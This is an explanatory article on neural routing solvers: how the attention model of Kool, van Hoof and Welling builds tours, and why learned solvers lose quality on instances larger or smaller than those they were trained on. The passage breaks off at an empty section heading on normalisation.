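# Learned neural solvers for routing and shortest-path problems: how attention models work and how they perform off their training distribution

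## Routing problems, shortest paths and how a learned solver is judged

A routing problem is to find the most efficient way to visit a set of places, such as the addresses on a courier's round or the holes to be drilled in a circuit board. Operations researchers have written algorithms for these problems since the 1950s. Over roughly the past decade, machine-learning researchers have instead trained neural networks on very large numbers of small random problems until the networks produce good solutions to new ones, without anyone writing a rule for choosing the next place. In *Survey on Neural Routing Solvers*, Ba, Lin and colleagues (2026) counted 344 such methods published up to November 2025. The best of them come close to optimal on problems that resemble their training problems, but do worse on others, sometimes much worse.

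### Three problems

An instance is one concrete problem with its numbers filled in. In the travelling salesman problem (TSP), an instance is a list of n cities with the distances between them, and the task is to find the shortest closed tour that visits every city once. If π₁, π₂, …, πₙ is the order of the visits and d is distance, the quantity to minimise is

d(π₁, π₂) + d(π₂, π₃) + … + d(πₙ₋₁, πₙ) + d(πₙ, π₁).

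Four cities at the corners of a 3 km by 4 km rectangle have only three different tours. The tour around the edge is 14 km long, and the two that use both diagonals are 16 km and 18 km. In general, n cities have (n−1)!/2 tours, so 20 cities have about 6 × 10¹⁶.

The capacitated vehicle routing problem (CVRP) adds a depot, a demand at each customer and a limit on what a vehicle can carry. The task is to serve every customer with routes that start and end at the depot, keeping the total distance as short as possible. For example, suppose one corner of the rectangle is the depot. The customer 3 km away needs 3 crates, the one at the opposite corner needs 5, and the one 4 km away needs 4. A van that holds 8 crates cannot carry all 12, and the best plan is a 12 km route through the first two customers plus an 8 km return trip to the last, 20 km in all. With the customers in the same places, the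 best total is 18 km for a van that holds 9 crates, and a van that holds 12 can follow the 14 km tour again.

The shortest-path problem is to find the path with the lowest total weight between two nodes of a graph. A graph is a set of nodes, some pairs of which are joined by edges, and here each edge has a weight. Suppose the edge S–T has weight 10, S–A has 2, A–T has 7, A–B has 3 and B–T has 1. The shortest path from S to T is S–A–B–T, with a total weight of 6.

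Shortest paths are easy to compute because the first part of any shortest path is itself a shortest path to the node where it ends. An algorithm therefore needs to keep only one number per node, the lowest cost found so far. Dijkstra's algorithm settles nodes in order of cost (here A at 2, B at 5, T at 6) and requires that no edge has a negative cost. The Bellman–Ford algorithm updates all nodes repeatedly and also works with negative edges, provided no cycle has a negative total. Both are exact, and their running time grows only as a small power of the size of the graph.

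In a half-finished tour, the best way onward from a city depends on which cities remain. The Held–Karp algorithm, an exact method for the TSP, therefore stores a number for every combination of current city and set of visited cities, and 100 cities have about 10³⁰ such sets. No known method avoids exponential growth on all instances, and there is strong reason to doubt that one exists. Richard Karp showed in 1972 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a graph has a cycle through every node exactly once. If each pair of nodes in a graph with n nodes is given distance 1 when an edge joins them and 2 otherwise, a tour of length n exists exactly when the graph has such a cycle. The TSP is therefore NP-hard, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. The CVRP is at least as hard, because it becomes the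 TSP when the vehicle is large enough to serve every customer in one trip.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, though, and a courier firm does not face the worst case every day. *Attention, Learn to Solve Routing Problems!* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2018), whose attention model much of the later work builds on, starts from this point. Someone who knows what kind of instance to expect wants an algorithm for that kind, and a network may be able to learn one.

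### The classical solvers

A heuristic is a rule that gives good solutions quickly without a guarantee that they are optimal. The simplest heuristics build one solution from scratch. Nearest neighbour starts at some city, repeatedly goes to the closest unvisited one, and finally returns to the start. It tends to leave stray cities behind, which it can then reach only by long jumps. Insertion heuristics grow a small closed tour, putting each new city i between the adjacent cities j and k where the detour d(j,i) + d(i,k) − d(j,k) is smallest. The next city can be the one nearest to the tour, the one farthest from it, or a random one. On 10,000 random instances of 100 cities, where the mean optimal length is 7.76, Kool and colleagues measured mean tour lengths of 9.68 for nearest neighbour, 9.46 for nearest insertion, 8.52 for random insertion and 8.35 for farthest insertion.

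Other heuristics, called local search, improve a finished solution. 2-opt deletes two edges, a–b and c–d, reconnects the pieces as a–c and b–d, which reverses the stretch in between, and keeps the change if the tour gets shorter. One such move turns the 16 km tour of the rectangle into the 14 km one. LKH-3, Keld Helsgaun's program based on the Lin–Kernighan heuristic, exchanges a variable number of edges per move. Its average tour length on the 100-city instances equals the optimum to two decimals.

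The usual baseline for the CVRP is hybrid genetic search (HGS), which keeps a population of solutions, combines pairs of them and runs local search on the offspring. HGS is a strong baseline on small instances but a weaker one on large ones. When Ba and colleagues gave the solvers a third of a second per customer on 110 public instances, HGS finished 0.29% above the best known solutions on instances with fewer than 1,000 customers, but 7.86% above them on the six instances with 10,000 or more. AILS-II, a newer heuristic that repeatedly perturbs and repairs a single solution, finished 0.57% and 1.58% above them on the same two groups. A learned solver that beats HGS at 10,000 customers has therefore beaten it far from the sizes it handles best. Ba and colleagues also object that most papers on learned solvers compare against heuristics weaker than the current best.

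Concorde is the standard exact solver for the TSP. It has a yes-or-no variable for every pair of cities, requires two chosen edges at each city, and first solves a relaxed version in which the variables may take fractional values. Wherever the result splits into separate loops, Concorde adds a subtour elimination constraint, which forbids the split, and solves again. If constraints alone are not enough, it branches on variables. It ends with a tour and a proof that no shorter one exists.

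The exact solver Concorde's running time varies enormously. Kool and colleagues report three minutes for all 10,000 of their 100-city instances on a 32-thread machine. Joshi, Cappart and colleagues (2020) report in *Learning the Travelling Salesperson Problem Requires Rethinking Generalization* that the largest instance Concorde had solved had 109,399 cities and took seven and a half months. Running time also depends on more than size. In *TSP instances that require exponentially many subtour elimination constraints*, Vercesi and Buchanan (2026) constructed instances, some of them ordinary points in the plane, on which Concorde's solving time grows exponentially. Such instances slow an exact solver down, but its answer stays correct. A network that builds one tour takes about as long on an unfamiliar instance as on a familiar one, and any damage is a longer tour, which nobody will notice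 without a reference solution.

### The optimality gap

The comparison with a reference solution is the optimality gap:

gap = 100 × (length found − optimal length) / optimal length.

For nearest neighbour at 100 cities, the gap is 100 × (9.68 − 7.76) / 7.76, or 24.7%. When the optimum is unknown, as for most large CVRP instances, the best known solution is the reference. If the reference comes from a heuristic run, the gap can be negative.

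A gap is hard to interpret without knowing how much search produced it. A network that assigns probabilities to the next city can take the most probable one at every step (greedy decoding), which gives a single tour, or it can draw many tours at random and keep the shortest. Kool and colleagues drew 1,280, and remark that with enough samples even a random policy does well on small instances. Joshi and colleagues kept their search small because a large one can hide a network's failure to carry over to new sizes. It also helps to compare the gap with that of a simple rule. On 100-city tours, random insertion has a gap of 9.7%, so a network with a gap of 10% does slightly worse than that rule.

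### What the networks train on

Nearly all of this work generates training instances by the same random process, which defines the training distribution. For the TSP, Kool and colleagues placed 20, 50 or 100 cities uniformly at random in a unit square, a choice they describe as neither easy nor artificially hard. For the CVRP, they placed the depot and customers in the same way, drew each demand from the whole numbers 1 to 9, and set the vehicle capacity to 50 for 100 customers. With a mean demand of 5, a full vehicle serves about ten customers.

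One reason training stops at 100 nodes is that supervised learning, one way to train a solver, needs solved examples for the network to imitate. Joshi and colleagues used Concorde to label 1.28 million instances of 20 to 50 cities, but their supervised models still stopped improving after enough passes through that fixed set. Labels for the CVRP are much harder to compute. Kool and colleagues found Gurobi, a general exact solver, impractical beyond 20 customers.

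Reinforcement learning needs no labels, because it adjusts the network according to the length of the tours the network itself produces. But it needs a lot of memory, because the computer must hold the calculations behind every step of every tour in a batch. The attention layers also compare every node with every other, so ten times the nodes means a hundred times the comparisons. Kool and colleagues had to halve their batches for the 100-customer CVRP. Joshi and colleagues trained directly on 200-city instances, using 12.8 million instances and 500 hours on university hardware, and the resulting model performed worse than farthest insertion. These difficulties make it appealing to train on small instances and use the model on larger ones with no further training, which is called zero-shot size generalisation.

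A test instance is off-distribution when the training recipe would be unlikely to produce it. Researchers have studied differences in size most. Layout can also differ, since real cities cluster and the holes in a circuit board lie in rows. In the CVRP, the demands and the capacity can change as well. If the capacity rises from 50 to 500, a vehicle serves about 100 customers and each route is nearly a TSP of its own, whereas at a capacity of 15 the plan is mostly short trips out and back. Distances may also be asymmetric, as when one-way streets make the trip from A to B longer than the trip back, and a network that takes only coordinates as input cannot represent this. Instances in the public libraries TSPLIB (for the TSP) and CVRPLIB (for the CVRP) often combine several of these differences, so a poor score on one instance does not identify the cause.

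### What growth in size does

Multiplying all coordinates by the same number leaves the best tour unchanged, so a larger map can always be shrunk to fit the unit square. This moves the cities closer together.

For a city away from the border, another random city falls within distance r with probability πr², so the chance that none of the other n − 1 cities does is (1 − πr²)ⁿ⁻¹, or approximately e^(−nπr²). Integrating this approximation over r from zero to infinity gives an expected distance to the nearest neighbour of about 1/(2√n), which is 0.05 for 100 cities and about 0.016 for 1,000.

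The length of the whole tour grows with n, and Beardwood, Halton and Hammersley proved in 1959 that the optimal length divided by √n approaches a constant. Numerical work puts the constant near 0.7124, and Dong and Cao (2026) proved in *New Bounds for the Euclidean TSP Constant* that it lies between 0.6421 and 0.8810. For 100 cities, 0.7124√n is 7.12, but the measured mean is 7.76. *The Traveling Salesman and Related Stochastic Problems* attributes the difference to cities near the border, which have fewer neighbours and so lengthen the tour. The excess hardly depends on n. It is 0.65, 0.66 and 0.64 at 20, 50 and 100 cities, based on the mean optimal lengths that Kool and colleagues give. For 1,000 cities the formula gives 22.53, and adding 0.64 predicts about 23.2. Solved samples average about 23.1.

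The table sets these figures beside the gaps that Ba and colleagues measured for two simple heuristics on uniform instances.

| Cities | Expected distance to nearest neighbour | Mean optimal tour | Mean step of that tour | Nearest neighbour, gap | Random insertion, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.050 | 7.76 | 0.078 | 24.7% | 9.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 23.1 | 0.023 | 25.0% | 13.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | about 72 | 0.007 | 23.9% | 14.0% |

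A square of side 0.32 cut out of a 1,000-city instance contains 100 cities on average. Enlarged a little more than three times, it looks like a training instance, except that the tour enters and leaves it. Nearest neighbour only compares distances, so the change of scale doesn't affect it, and its gap stays near 25% at every size. A network that takes raw coordinates as input receives coordinate differences between nearby cities a third as large as in training, and has to choose among ten times as many cities. Either change could hurt its performance. Ba and colleagues list rescaling the coordinates and reducing the set of candidate cities as the respective remedies.

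### Why anyone wants a learned solver

There is little practical reason to use a learned solver for the plain TSP at 100 cities, because Concorde solves 10,000 instances to proven optimality in three minutes. Kool and colleagues say they do not aim to beat it. The case is stronger for the CVRP. LKH-3 needed 13 hours for 10,000 instances of 100 customers on their 32-thread machine, while the attention model took eight seconds on one graphics card and produced routes 7.3% longer. The hardware differs, so the speed comparison is rough, but a firm that must re-plan thousands of small routes within seconds might well accept the longer routes.

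The other motive for learned solvers is to handle problems nobody has studied. Real operations add their own constraints, and a solver like Concorde or HGS takes specialists years to develop. A network trained by reinforcement learning needs a way to score solutions and a way to rule out illegal moves, and in principle the same training procedure can then be reused for the next variant. Kool and colleagues acknowledge that many practical constraints cannot be enforced simply by ruling out illegal moves at each step.

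Neither motive applies to shortest paths, where Dijkstra's algorithm is already fast and always right. Researchers train networks on them because the correct rule is known, so they can check whether a network has learned that rule or a different one that gives the same answers on the training graphs.

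## The attention model of Kool, van Hoof and Welling

### Pointer networks and training without labels

An ordinary neural classifier chooses from a fixed list of outputs, but a network that builds a tour has to choose among however many cities the instance contains. The way round this came from Vinyals, Fortunato and Jaitly (2015), in *Pointer Networks*. Their network computes a score for every city in the input,

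u_j = v · tanh(W₁e_j + W₂d),

where e_j is a vector that describes city j, d is a vector that describes the state of the tour so far, and W₁, W₂ and v are learned. It then turns the scores into probabilities. The list of options is the input itself, so one network can handle 10 cities or 50.

Vinyals and colleagues trained by imitation on a million solved instances. They computed optimal tours with the Held–Karp algorithm up to 20 cities and used approximate algorithms above that. In an early test on larger instances, a network trained on 5 to 20 cities did nearly as well at 25 and 30 cities as an implementation of Christofides' heuristic, a classical approximation algorithm. At 40 cities its tours averaged 5.91 in length, compared with 5.23 for the heuristic, and at 50 they averaged 7.66, about a third longer than the optimum.

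Bello, Pham and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Combinatorial Optimization with Reinforcement Learning*, kept the pointer network but trained it by reinforcement learning on tour length instead of on labels. They objected that labels are hard to produce and that copying another algorithm's tours is only a means to finding short ones. On 100-city instances, their network's greedy tours had an average length of 8.30, compared with 10.81 for a pointer network trained on a million optimal tours and 7.77 for optimal tours. Sampling 1.28 million tours per instance reduced the average to 7.88 but took 44 minutes per instance on one graphics card.

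Both groups used recurrent networks, which process the cities one at a time, so their output depends on the order in which the cities are listed, even though a set of cities has no order. Kool, van Hoof and Welling replaced the recurrent parts with attention, the mechanism behind the Transformer networks used for language. Ba and colleagues list this model as the first neural routing solver with a Transformer encoder and decoder.

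### The encoder

The encoder turns the cities into vectors once, at the start. The decoder then uses those vectors to choose one city after another.

The encoder's first operation is a linear projection of each city's two coordinates x_i:

h_i = W x_i + b.

W and b are the same for every city, and h_i, a list of 128 numbers, is the city's embedding. At this point the embedding holds only the city's own position. Three attention layers then mix in information about the other cities. Each layer multiplies every embedding by learned matrices to get three shorter vectors, a query q, a key k and a value v. The weight of city j in the update of city i is

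a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √16) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √16),

and the update itself is the weighted average Σ_j a_ij v_j. The 16 is the length of the query and key vectors. Dividing by its square root keeps the products from growing with that length. The operation that exponentiates scores and divides them by their sum is called a softmax, and it turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to one.

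Eight such calculations, called heads, run in parallel with separate matrices, so different heads can respond to different relations between cities. The layer combines their results, adds the combined result to the old embedding and normalises the sum. It then passes each embedding through a small two-layer network and adds the output to that embedding.

Language transformers add a positional encoding to each word because word order affects meaning. Kool and colleagues omit this encoding, so reordering the input cities reorders their embeddings without changing them.

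The model has about 700,000 learned parameters, and the sizes of its parameter matrices don't depend on the number of cities. A network trained on 100 cities can therefore run on 1,000 without any change, but its tours are not guaranteed to stay good.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural TSP Solvers* (Narad, Boussioux and Wagner, 2025) examines what the finished embeddings contain. Narad and colleagues trained a network of this design on problems with 100 uniformly placed cities, then fitted a sparse autoencoder to its embeddings. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that re-expresses each embedding as a combination of a few elements from a large learned dictionary. Some elements were active mainly for cities on the convex hull (the outer boundary of the point set), some for cities in dense regions, and some along lines that divide the map. The network learned these patterns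 from the tour-length signal, without labels for hulls or clusters. Narad and colleagues found the patterns by overlaying activations on maps, and they did not test whether these features influence the choice of the next city.

### One step of the decoder

At each step the decoder joins three vectors end to end to form a context vector:

c = [mean of all embeddings ; embedding of the last city visited ; embedding of the first city].

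The tour continues from the last city and has to return to the first. At the very first step neither exists, and two learned vectors fill the gap. An eight-head attention step, with the context as its query and the unvisited cities as keys and values, turns c into a refined query q. The final scores are

u_j = 10 · tanh(q · k_j / √128) for unvisited cities, and u_j = −∞ for visited ones,

and a softmax over the u_j gives the probability of each city. The −∞ is the mask. It makes the probability of a visited city exactly zero, so the network cannot produce an invalid tour. The tanh function squeezes its input between −1 and 1, which keeps the scores between −10 and 10. Kool and colleagues took this clipping over from Bello and colleagues, who found that it helps exploration and brings small gains. Without a limit, one score could grow so large that the network would sample the same tour every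 time and get no information about the alternatives.

This example reuses the 3 km by 4 km rectangle, with corners A, B, C and D in order and A–B as a short side. The tour has started at A. The scaled dot products in the table are invented.

| City | Scaled dot product | 10 · tanh | Exponential | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | masked | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 4.62 | 101.6 | 0.66 |
| C | 0.2 | 1.97 | 7.2 | 0.05 |
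| D | 0.4 | 3.80 | 44.7 | 0.29 |

Greedy decoding picks B. Sampling picks D 29% of the time, which does no harm because the 14 km tour can run in either direction. Sampling picks C 5% of the time, which makes the tour longer, because C is diagonally opposite A and every tour that starts A–C is 16 or 18 km long.

Suppose the tour goes to B. The last-city part of the context now holds B's embedding, and the mask covers A and B. If the new products are 0.6 for C and 0.1 for D, the clipped scores are 5.37 and 1.00, and C gets probability 0.99. D is then the only city left, so it gets probability 1. The tour A–B–C–D therefore has probability 0.66 × 0.99 × 1, or 0.65, given a start at A.

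Only the query changes from step to step, while the embeddings stay fixed after encoding, so decoding takes little compute. At the 90th step of a 100-city tour, when 11 cities remain, their embeddings are still the ones computed for all 100. Ba and colleagues describe a later shift towards heavier decoders that recompute the embeddings as the tour grows.

### Training against a frozen copy

The training objective is the mean length of the tours that the network samples. For an instance s and a sampled tour π of length L(π), the REINFORCE rule, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, estimates the gradient of that mean as

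(L(π) − b(s)) · ∇ log p(π | s).

The second factor is the direction of weight change that makes π more probable. A training step moves the weights in the opposite direction to the product, so a tour longer than the baseline b(s) becomes less probable and a shorter one more probable.

The baseline b(s) does not bias the gradient estimate as long as it does not depend on the sampled tour. The mean of ∇ log p over all tours is Σ p ∇ log p = Σ ∇p, the gradient of the total probability, which is zero because the total is always 1. Subtracting b(s) therefore leaves the average estimate unchanged, but it greatly reduces the noise. Without it, each update would lower the probability of a sampled 100-city tour in proportion to its length of about 8, and the useful signal would be the difference of a few tenths in length between good and bad tours.

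The simplest baseline is a running average of recent tour lengths. Bello and colleagues pointed out that when an instance's optimal tour is longer than this average, training discourages even that tour. They used a critic instead, a second network that predicts the expected tour length for each instance. Kool and colleagues use a greedy rollout. They keep a frozen copy of the best network so far, use it to build one greedy tour on the same instance, and take that tour's length as b(s).

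Suppose the frozen copy produces the 14 km tour on the rectangle. If the network in training samples A–C–D–B, at 16 km, the difference is +2 and the update lowers the probability of that tour. If it samples A–D–C–B, also 14 km, the difference is zero and the sample causes no update. If the frozen copy had produced the 16 km tour, a 14 km sample would give a difference of −2, and the update would raise its probability. Training thus pushes the network toward tours shorter than the greedy tours of its earlier version.

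The copy stays frozen for a whole epoch, a block of 2,500 batches of 512 new instances, so that the baseline does not shift with every update. At the end of the epoch, the current network and the frozen copy both solve the same 10,000 separate instances greedily. For each instance, let d be the current network's tour length minus the frozen copy's. A one-sided paired t-test then computes

t = mean(d) / (standard deviation of d / √10,000)

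and the current network replaces the copy only if its advantage is significant at the 5% level. For example, if the new tours are shorter by 0.004 on average and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.2, then t = −0.004/0.002 = −2. The probability of a value that low by chance is about 2.3%, so the copy is due for replacement. Pairing lets the test detect such a small improvement, because the large variation in length from one instance to the next cancels out. After each replacement Kool and colleagues draw 10,000 new test instances, so that the network does not overfit to the old ones. In the first epoch they use a running average, because a nearly random network makes a poor yardstick.

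Each tour from the frozen copy takes extra computation but little memory, because the copy needs no gradients. Kool and colleagues found the rollout baseline more efficient than a learned value function, and they credit both the network and the training method for the improvement over earlier work. They trained for 100 epochs, or 128 million instances, which took about 46 hours on two graphics cards for 100-city problems.

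### Changes for vehicle routing

For the CVRP, each customer's input has a third number, its demand divided by the vehicle capacity, so a demand of 5 with a capacity of 50 gives the same value as a demand of 50 with a capacity of 500. The depot has its own projection matrix.

The context vector now holds the mean embedding, the embedding of the last location and the remaining fraction of the vehicle's capacity. It no longer includes the first city, because every route begins and ends at the depot. The mask excludes customers already served and customers whose demand exceeds the remaining capacity. It also excludes the depot when the vehicle is already there, which prevents empty trips.

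In the earlier example with a van of 8 crates, the three customers' demands of 3, 5 and 4 become 0.375, 0.625 and 0.5. After the first customer, 0.625 of the capacity remains, so the van can visit either of the others next. Going to the customer at the opposite corner uses up the remaining capacity, the mask leaves only the depot as the next stop, and the completed plan has the optimal length of 20 km. Going to the customer with demand 0.5 instead leaves 0.125, so the van has to return to the depot and make a separate 10 km trip to the opposite corner, for a total of 22 km. The mask allows both plans, so choosing the better one depends on the learned scores.

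### Results at the training size

Kool and colleagues trained a separate network for each problem and size, and tested each on 10,000 new instances from its own training distribution. The table gives the mean optimality gaps. For the CVRP, the gaps are measured against the exact solver Gurobi at 20 customers and against LKH-3 at 50 and 100.

| Problem and method | 20 nodes | 50 nodes | 100 nodes |
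|---|---|---|---|
| TSP, attention model, greedy | 0.34% | 1.76% | 4.53% |
| TSP, attention model, best of 1,280 samples | 0.08% | 0.52% | 2.26% |
| TSP, farthest insertion | 2.36% | 5.53% | 7.59% |
| TSP, nearest neighbour | 17.23% | 22.94% | 24.73% |
| CVRP, attention model, greedy | 4.97% | 5.86% | 7.34% |
| CVRP, attention model, best of 1,280 samples | 2.49% | 2.40% | 3.72% |

The greedy network beats the best of the simple insertion rules at every size, but its lead at 100 cities is only three percentage points. It also improves on the pointer network of Bello and colleagues, whose greedy tours average 8.30 in length, about 6.8% above the optimum. Sampling halves the gap at 100 cities, but it took an hour for the 10,000 instances, much longer than Concorde took to solve them exactly. On the CVRP, sampling took about two hours, roughly a sixth of LKH-3's time.

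Kool and colleagues wanted to show that one method, with a single set of hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the number of layers), can learn good heuristics for several routing problems. They were not trying to compete with Concorde. With the same hyperparameters, they also trained networks for a CVRP in which several vehicles may share one customer's delivery, for the orienteering problem, in which a traveller collects as much prize value as possible within a length limit, and for two versions of a TSP in which the traveller may skip cities at a penalty.

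### Away from the training size

Kool and colleagues also tested their networks, trained on 20, 50 and 100 cities, on instances of 5 to 125 cities. Each network did best near its training size and got worse as instances became smaller or larger. Since all three networks have the same architecture, Kool and colleagues concluded that each specialises in the size it was trained on. They suggested choosing, for each instance, the network that performs best in validation at that size. This works only for sizes at which training is feasible.

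Kool, van Hoof and Welling considered the decline expected and cited the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Under this theorem, all search algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems, so an algorithm that gains on one class of problems has to lose on others. This is a weak explanation. The theorem rules out a method that is best everywhere, but it doesn't explain why a network trained on 100 cities should fail at 200, and the nearest-neighbour heuristic's gap to the optimal tour barely changes with size.

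Solution quality drops substantially even within the range of that test. *On Learning Paradigms for the Travelling Salesman Problem* (2019) reports an optimality gap of 15.21% on 100-city instances, with greedy decoding, for a reinforcement-learning model trained on 20-city instances. Farthest insertion and random insertion both do better. Joshi and colleagues later studied which parts of the model and its training affect this drop in quality.

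Askari, Teymourian and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers*, extended the range to 1,000 cities. They tested an attention model trained on 100 uniformly distributed cities, with greedy decoding, and also counted how often each tour crosses itself, which an optimal tour in the plane never does.

| Cities | Optimality gap | Crossings per tour |
|---|---|---|
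| 20 | 8.2% | 0.5 |
| 50 | 4.3% | 0.1 |
| 100 | 4.4% | 0.2 |
| 200 | 8.2% | 0.9 |
| 500 | 21.0% | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 34.8% | 11.9 |

The 4.4% at 100 cities is close to the 4.53% from 2018. At 1,000 cities the network does worse than nearest neighbour (25.0%) and much worse than random insertion (13.1%).

The row for 20 cities is the clearest evidence of specialisation. The network trained at 20 cities comes within 0.34% of the optimum, while the network trained at 100 has a gap of 8.2%, almost twice its gap at 100 cities. Instances with 20 cities are easier than those with 100, so difficulty cannot be the cause. Search can hide this weakness. *On Learning Paradigms* reports a gap of only 2.39% at 20 cities for a reinforcement-learning model trained at 100 when it uses beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial tours at each step.

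Twelve crossings in a 1,000-city tour can hardly make it a third too long, so most of the excess must come from the tour's overall route. Askari and colleagues found that the attention model follows a rigid pattern, sweeping anti-clockwise around the map from its starting city while moving back and forth between the outer and inner layers of points. POMO, a 2020 extension that trains a similar network on many starting cities per instance, does the same clockwise. As instances grow, this in-and-out movement becomes more pronounced relative to other solvers, which Askari and colleagues suggest partly explains the growing gap.

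They attribute the pattern to the light decoder, which leaves little room to adapt to the surroundings of the current city. To look for signs of planning, they trained linear classifiers to predict the network's later choices from its internal vectors. The classifiers identified the next city almost perfectly, but their accuracy fell sharply for cities two or more steps ahead, especially on larger instances. This is consistent with a model that chooses each city without working out the route beyond it, but it doesn't prove that the attention model never looks ahead, because a linear classifier can miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form.

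## The experiment that isolated size generalisation

Kool and colleagues showed that each of their networks does best near its training size, but they could not show why, because all three networks shared one design and one training method. In a paper released in 2020 and revised in 2022, Joshi and colleagues tried to separate the possible causes. They changed one component of a solver at a time, trained each version on small instances and measured how well it performed on larger ones.

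### The set-up

Their base model keeps the step-by-step decoder of the attention model but uses a graph neural network as its encoder. In such a network each city has a set of neighbours, and every layer updates the city's embedding from theirs:

h_i ← h_i + ReLU(Norm(U h_i + Aggr_j (g_ij ⊙ V h_j))).

U and V are learned matrices, and V h_j is the message from neighbour j. The gate g_ij scales each component of the message by a number between 0 and 1, computed from the two cities' embeddings and the distance between them. Aggr combines the messages by taking their sum, mean or maximum. Norm brings the result to a standard scale, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. An attention layer works similarly, with every city as a neighbour and a weighted mean as the aggregation.

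Three such layers and the decoder have about 350,000 parameters, half as many as the attention model. The training instances have 20 to 50 cities. The networks learn to imitate Concorde's tours in ten passes through 1.28 million instances, except in experiments that test the learning method. The test set holds 25,600 instances, with 1,280 at each size from 10 to 200 cities in steps of 10. Decoding uses a beam search that keeps 128 partial tours. Farthest insertion is the benchmark for good generalisation.

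Joshi and colleagues trained on only a tenth of the 128 million instances that Kool and colleagues used, and their largest test size is only four times their largest training size. They argue that a design suited to the TSP should not need hundreds of millions of examples to learn instances that simple heuristics already handle. This is a fair way to rank designs by efficiency, but the ranking may change with a larger training budget, and later work did overturn parts of it.

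### Larger and mixed training sizes

The network trained on 200-city instances took 500 hours to train. An identical network, also trained by reinforcement learning but on instances of 20 to 50 cities, took about 16 hours and did better at 200 cities. Fine-tuning this second network on 1.28 million 200-city instances improved it further, as did active search, a technique from Bello and colleagues that continues training on the test instances. Farthest insertion still beat all these models.

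The advantage of training on small instances and then fine-tuning on larger ones has held up in later work. In *Size Generalization for Diffusion Routing Solvers*, Davidovitch, Meirom and colleagues (2026) credit this approach to Joshi and colleagues and apply it to a diffusion solver, which starts with all edges of the tour hidden and fills them in over several rounds. They train the solver on small solved instances, then fine-tune it by reinforcement learning at the target size, up to 10,000 nodes.

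At least one kind of network can be trained directly on large instances. Min and Gomes (2024), in *On Size and Hardness Generalization in Unsupervised Learning*, trained on just 5,000 instances of 400, 1,000 or 2,000 cities. Their network outputs a table of edge probabilities, and the training loss is the expected length of the chosen edges plus a penalty when the probabilities into or out of a city do not add up to one. This loss needs neither labels nor sampled tours, so it avoids the most compute-intensive part of reinforcement learning. The network trained on 2,000-city instances had a gap of 1.16% on 1,000-city instances, but only after a local search had turned its table into a tour. The result therefore does not contradict what Joshi and colleagues found for a decoder that builds tours by itself.

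Joshi and colleagues trained five identical networks, four of them on a single size (20, 50, 100 or 200 cities) and one on a mixture of 20 to 50. The mixture kept performance steady between 20 and 50 cities, but beyond 50 it was no better than training on 50 alone. Adding smaller instances to the training data apparently does not help a network on larger ones. The network trained on 20 cities failed at large sizes, and the one trained on 100 did poorly on very small instances. Only the 100-city network beat farthest insertion at 200 cities, and one pass through its training data took about eight hours, compared with two for the mixture.

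In *GELD*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic about mixing sizes. They credit their two-stage training on instances of different sizes with better generalisation. But they also introduce a new architecture, so their overall result does not isolate the effect of mixing.

### Which cities count as neighbours

A graph network can connect each city to all the others or only to nearby ones. Joshi and colleagues tested two ways of limiting the connections. One links each city to a fixed number of nearest neighbours, and the other links it to a fixed share of all cities, such as the nearest 20%. Both sped up learning at the training sizes, but only the fixed share generalised better to larger instances than the full graph did.

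The proposed explanation is the graph's diameter, the number of hops needed to cross it. In a unit square with uniformly placed cities, the nearest 20% to a central city fill a disc of area 0.2, so its radius is √(0.2/π), or 0.25, at every instance size. Three layers pass information along three hops, so it can travel up to about 0.76 of the square's side. With a fixed 10 neighbours, the radius is also 0.25 at 50 cities but shrinks to 0.13 at 200, where three hops cover only 0.38.

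The fixed share has two drawbacks. The number of connections grows with the square of the number of cities, from 8,000 at 200 cities to 20 million at 10,000. The fixed share can also disconnect the graph when cities cluster, a problem that could not show up on the uniform test instances. If 200 cities form two distant clusters of 100, the 40 nearest neighbours of every city lie in its own cluster, and no information passes between the clusters.

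In *Less Is More*, Lischka, Wu and colleagues (2024) raise this disconnection problem for nearest-neighbour graphs and propose choosing edges with a variant of the minimum spanning tree, which keeps the graph connected. They trained a graph attention network on 20,000 instances of 100 cities, and its gap was 15.66% with all cities as neighbours and 0.7% with a well-chosen sparse graph. This strongly supports thinning the graph, but they compared the graphs only at the training size and did not test the diameter explanation.

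### Why sums fail on larger graphs

On instances of 20 to 50 cities, networks that combined information from neighbours by sum, mean or maximum performed equally well. On larger instances, the networks using the mean or maximum beat an attention encoder, while the network using the sum did worse than an encoder that ignored neighbours.

With a 20% share, a city has 4 to 10 neighbours in training and 40 at 200 cities. As an illustration, suppose each message is a random number between 0 and 1. The average results are then:

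| Cities | Neighbours | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| 50 | 10 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.91 |
| 200 | 40 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.98 |

The sum at 200 cities is four times the largest average from training, so later layers receive embeddings outside the range they learned to handle. The term U h_i, which carries the city's own position, is also four times smaller relative to the sum of its neighbours' messages. Rescaling afterwards does not fully fix the problem, because it divides both by the same number and leaves their ratio unchanged. Joshi and colleagues found that the lengths of the embedding vectors were stable across sizes with the maximum, but fluctuated and grew with the sum.

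In theory the sum is more expressive than the mean or maximum, because only the sum can distinguish two identical neighbours from four. Here the number of neighbours mostly reflects instance size, so this ability hurts size generalisation. The finding also depends on the graph. Joshi and colleagues compared aggregations after settling on the 20% share, and with a fixed number of neighbours the count would not have grown with instance size.

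Attention weights always add up to one, so an attention layer does not have the sum's problem, but it can lose focus as the number of cities grows. If one nearby city scores 3 higher than all the others, the softmax gives it a weight of 0.29 among 50 cities and 0.09 among 200, because the combined weight of the irrelevant cities grows with their number. Davidovitch and colleagues observed a similar effect in trained networks. A plain Transformer trained on 100 cities attended mostly to close neighbours at that size but lost this preference at 1,000. A version that also averaged over a nearest-neighbour graph in every layer kept the preference.

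### Normalisation and its stored statistics

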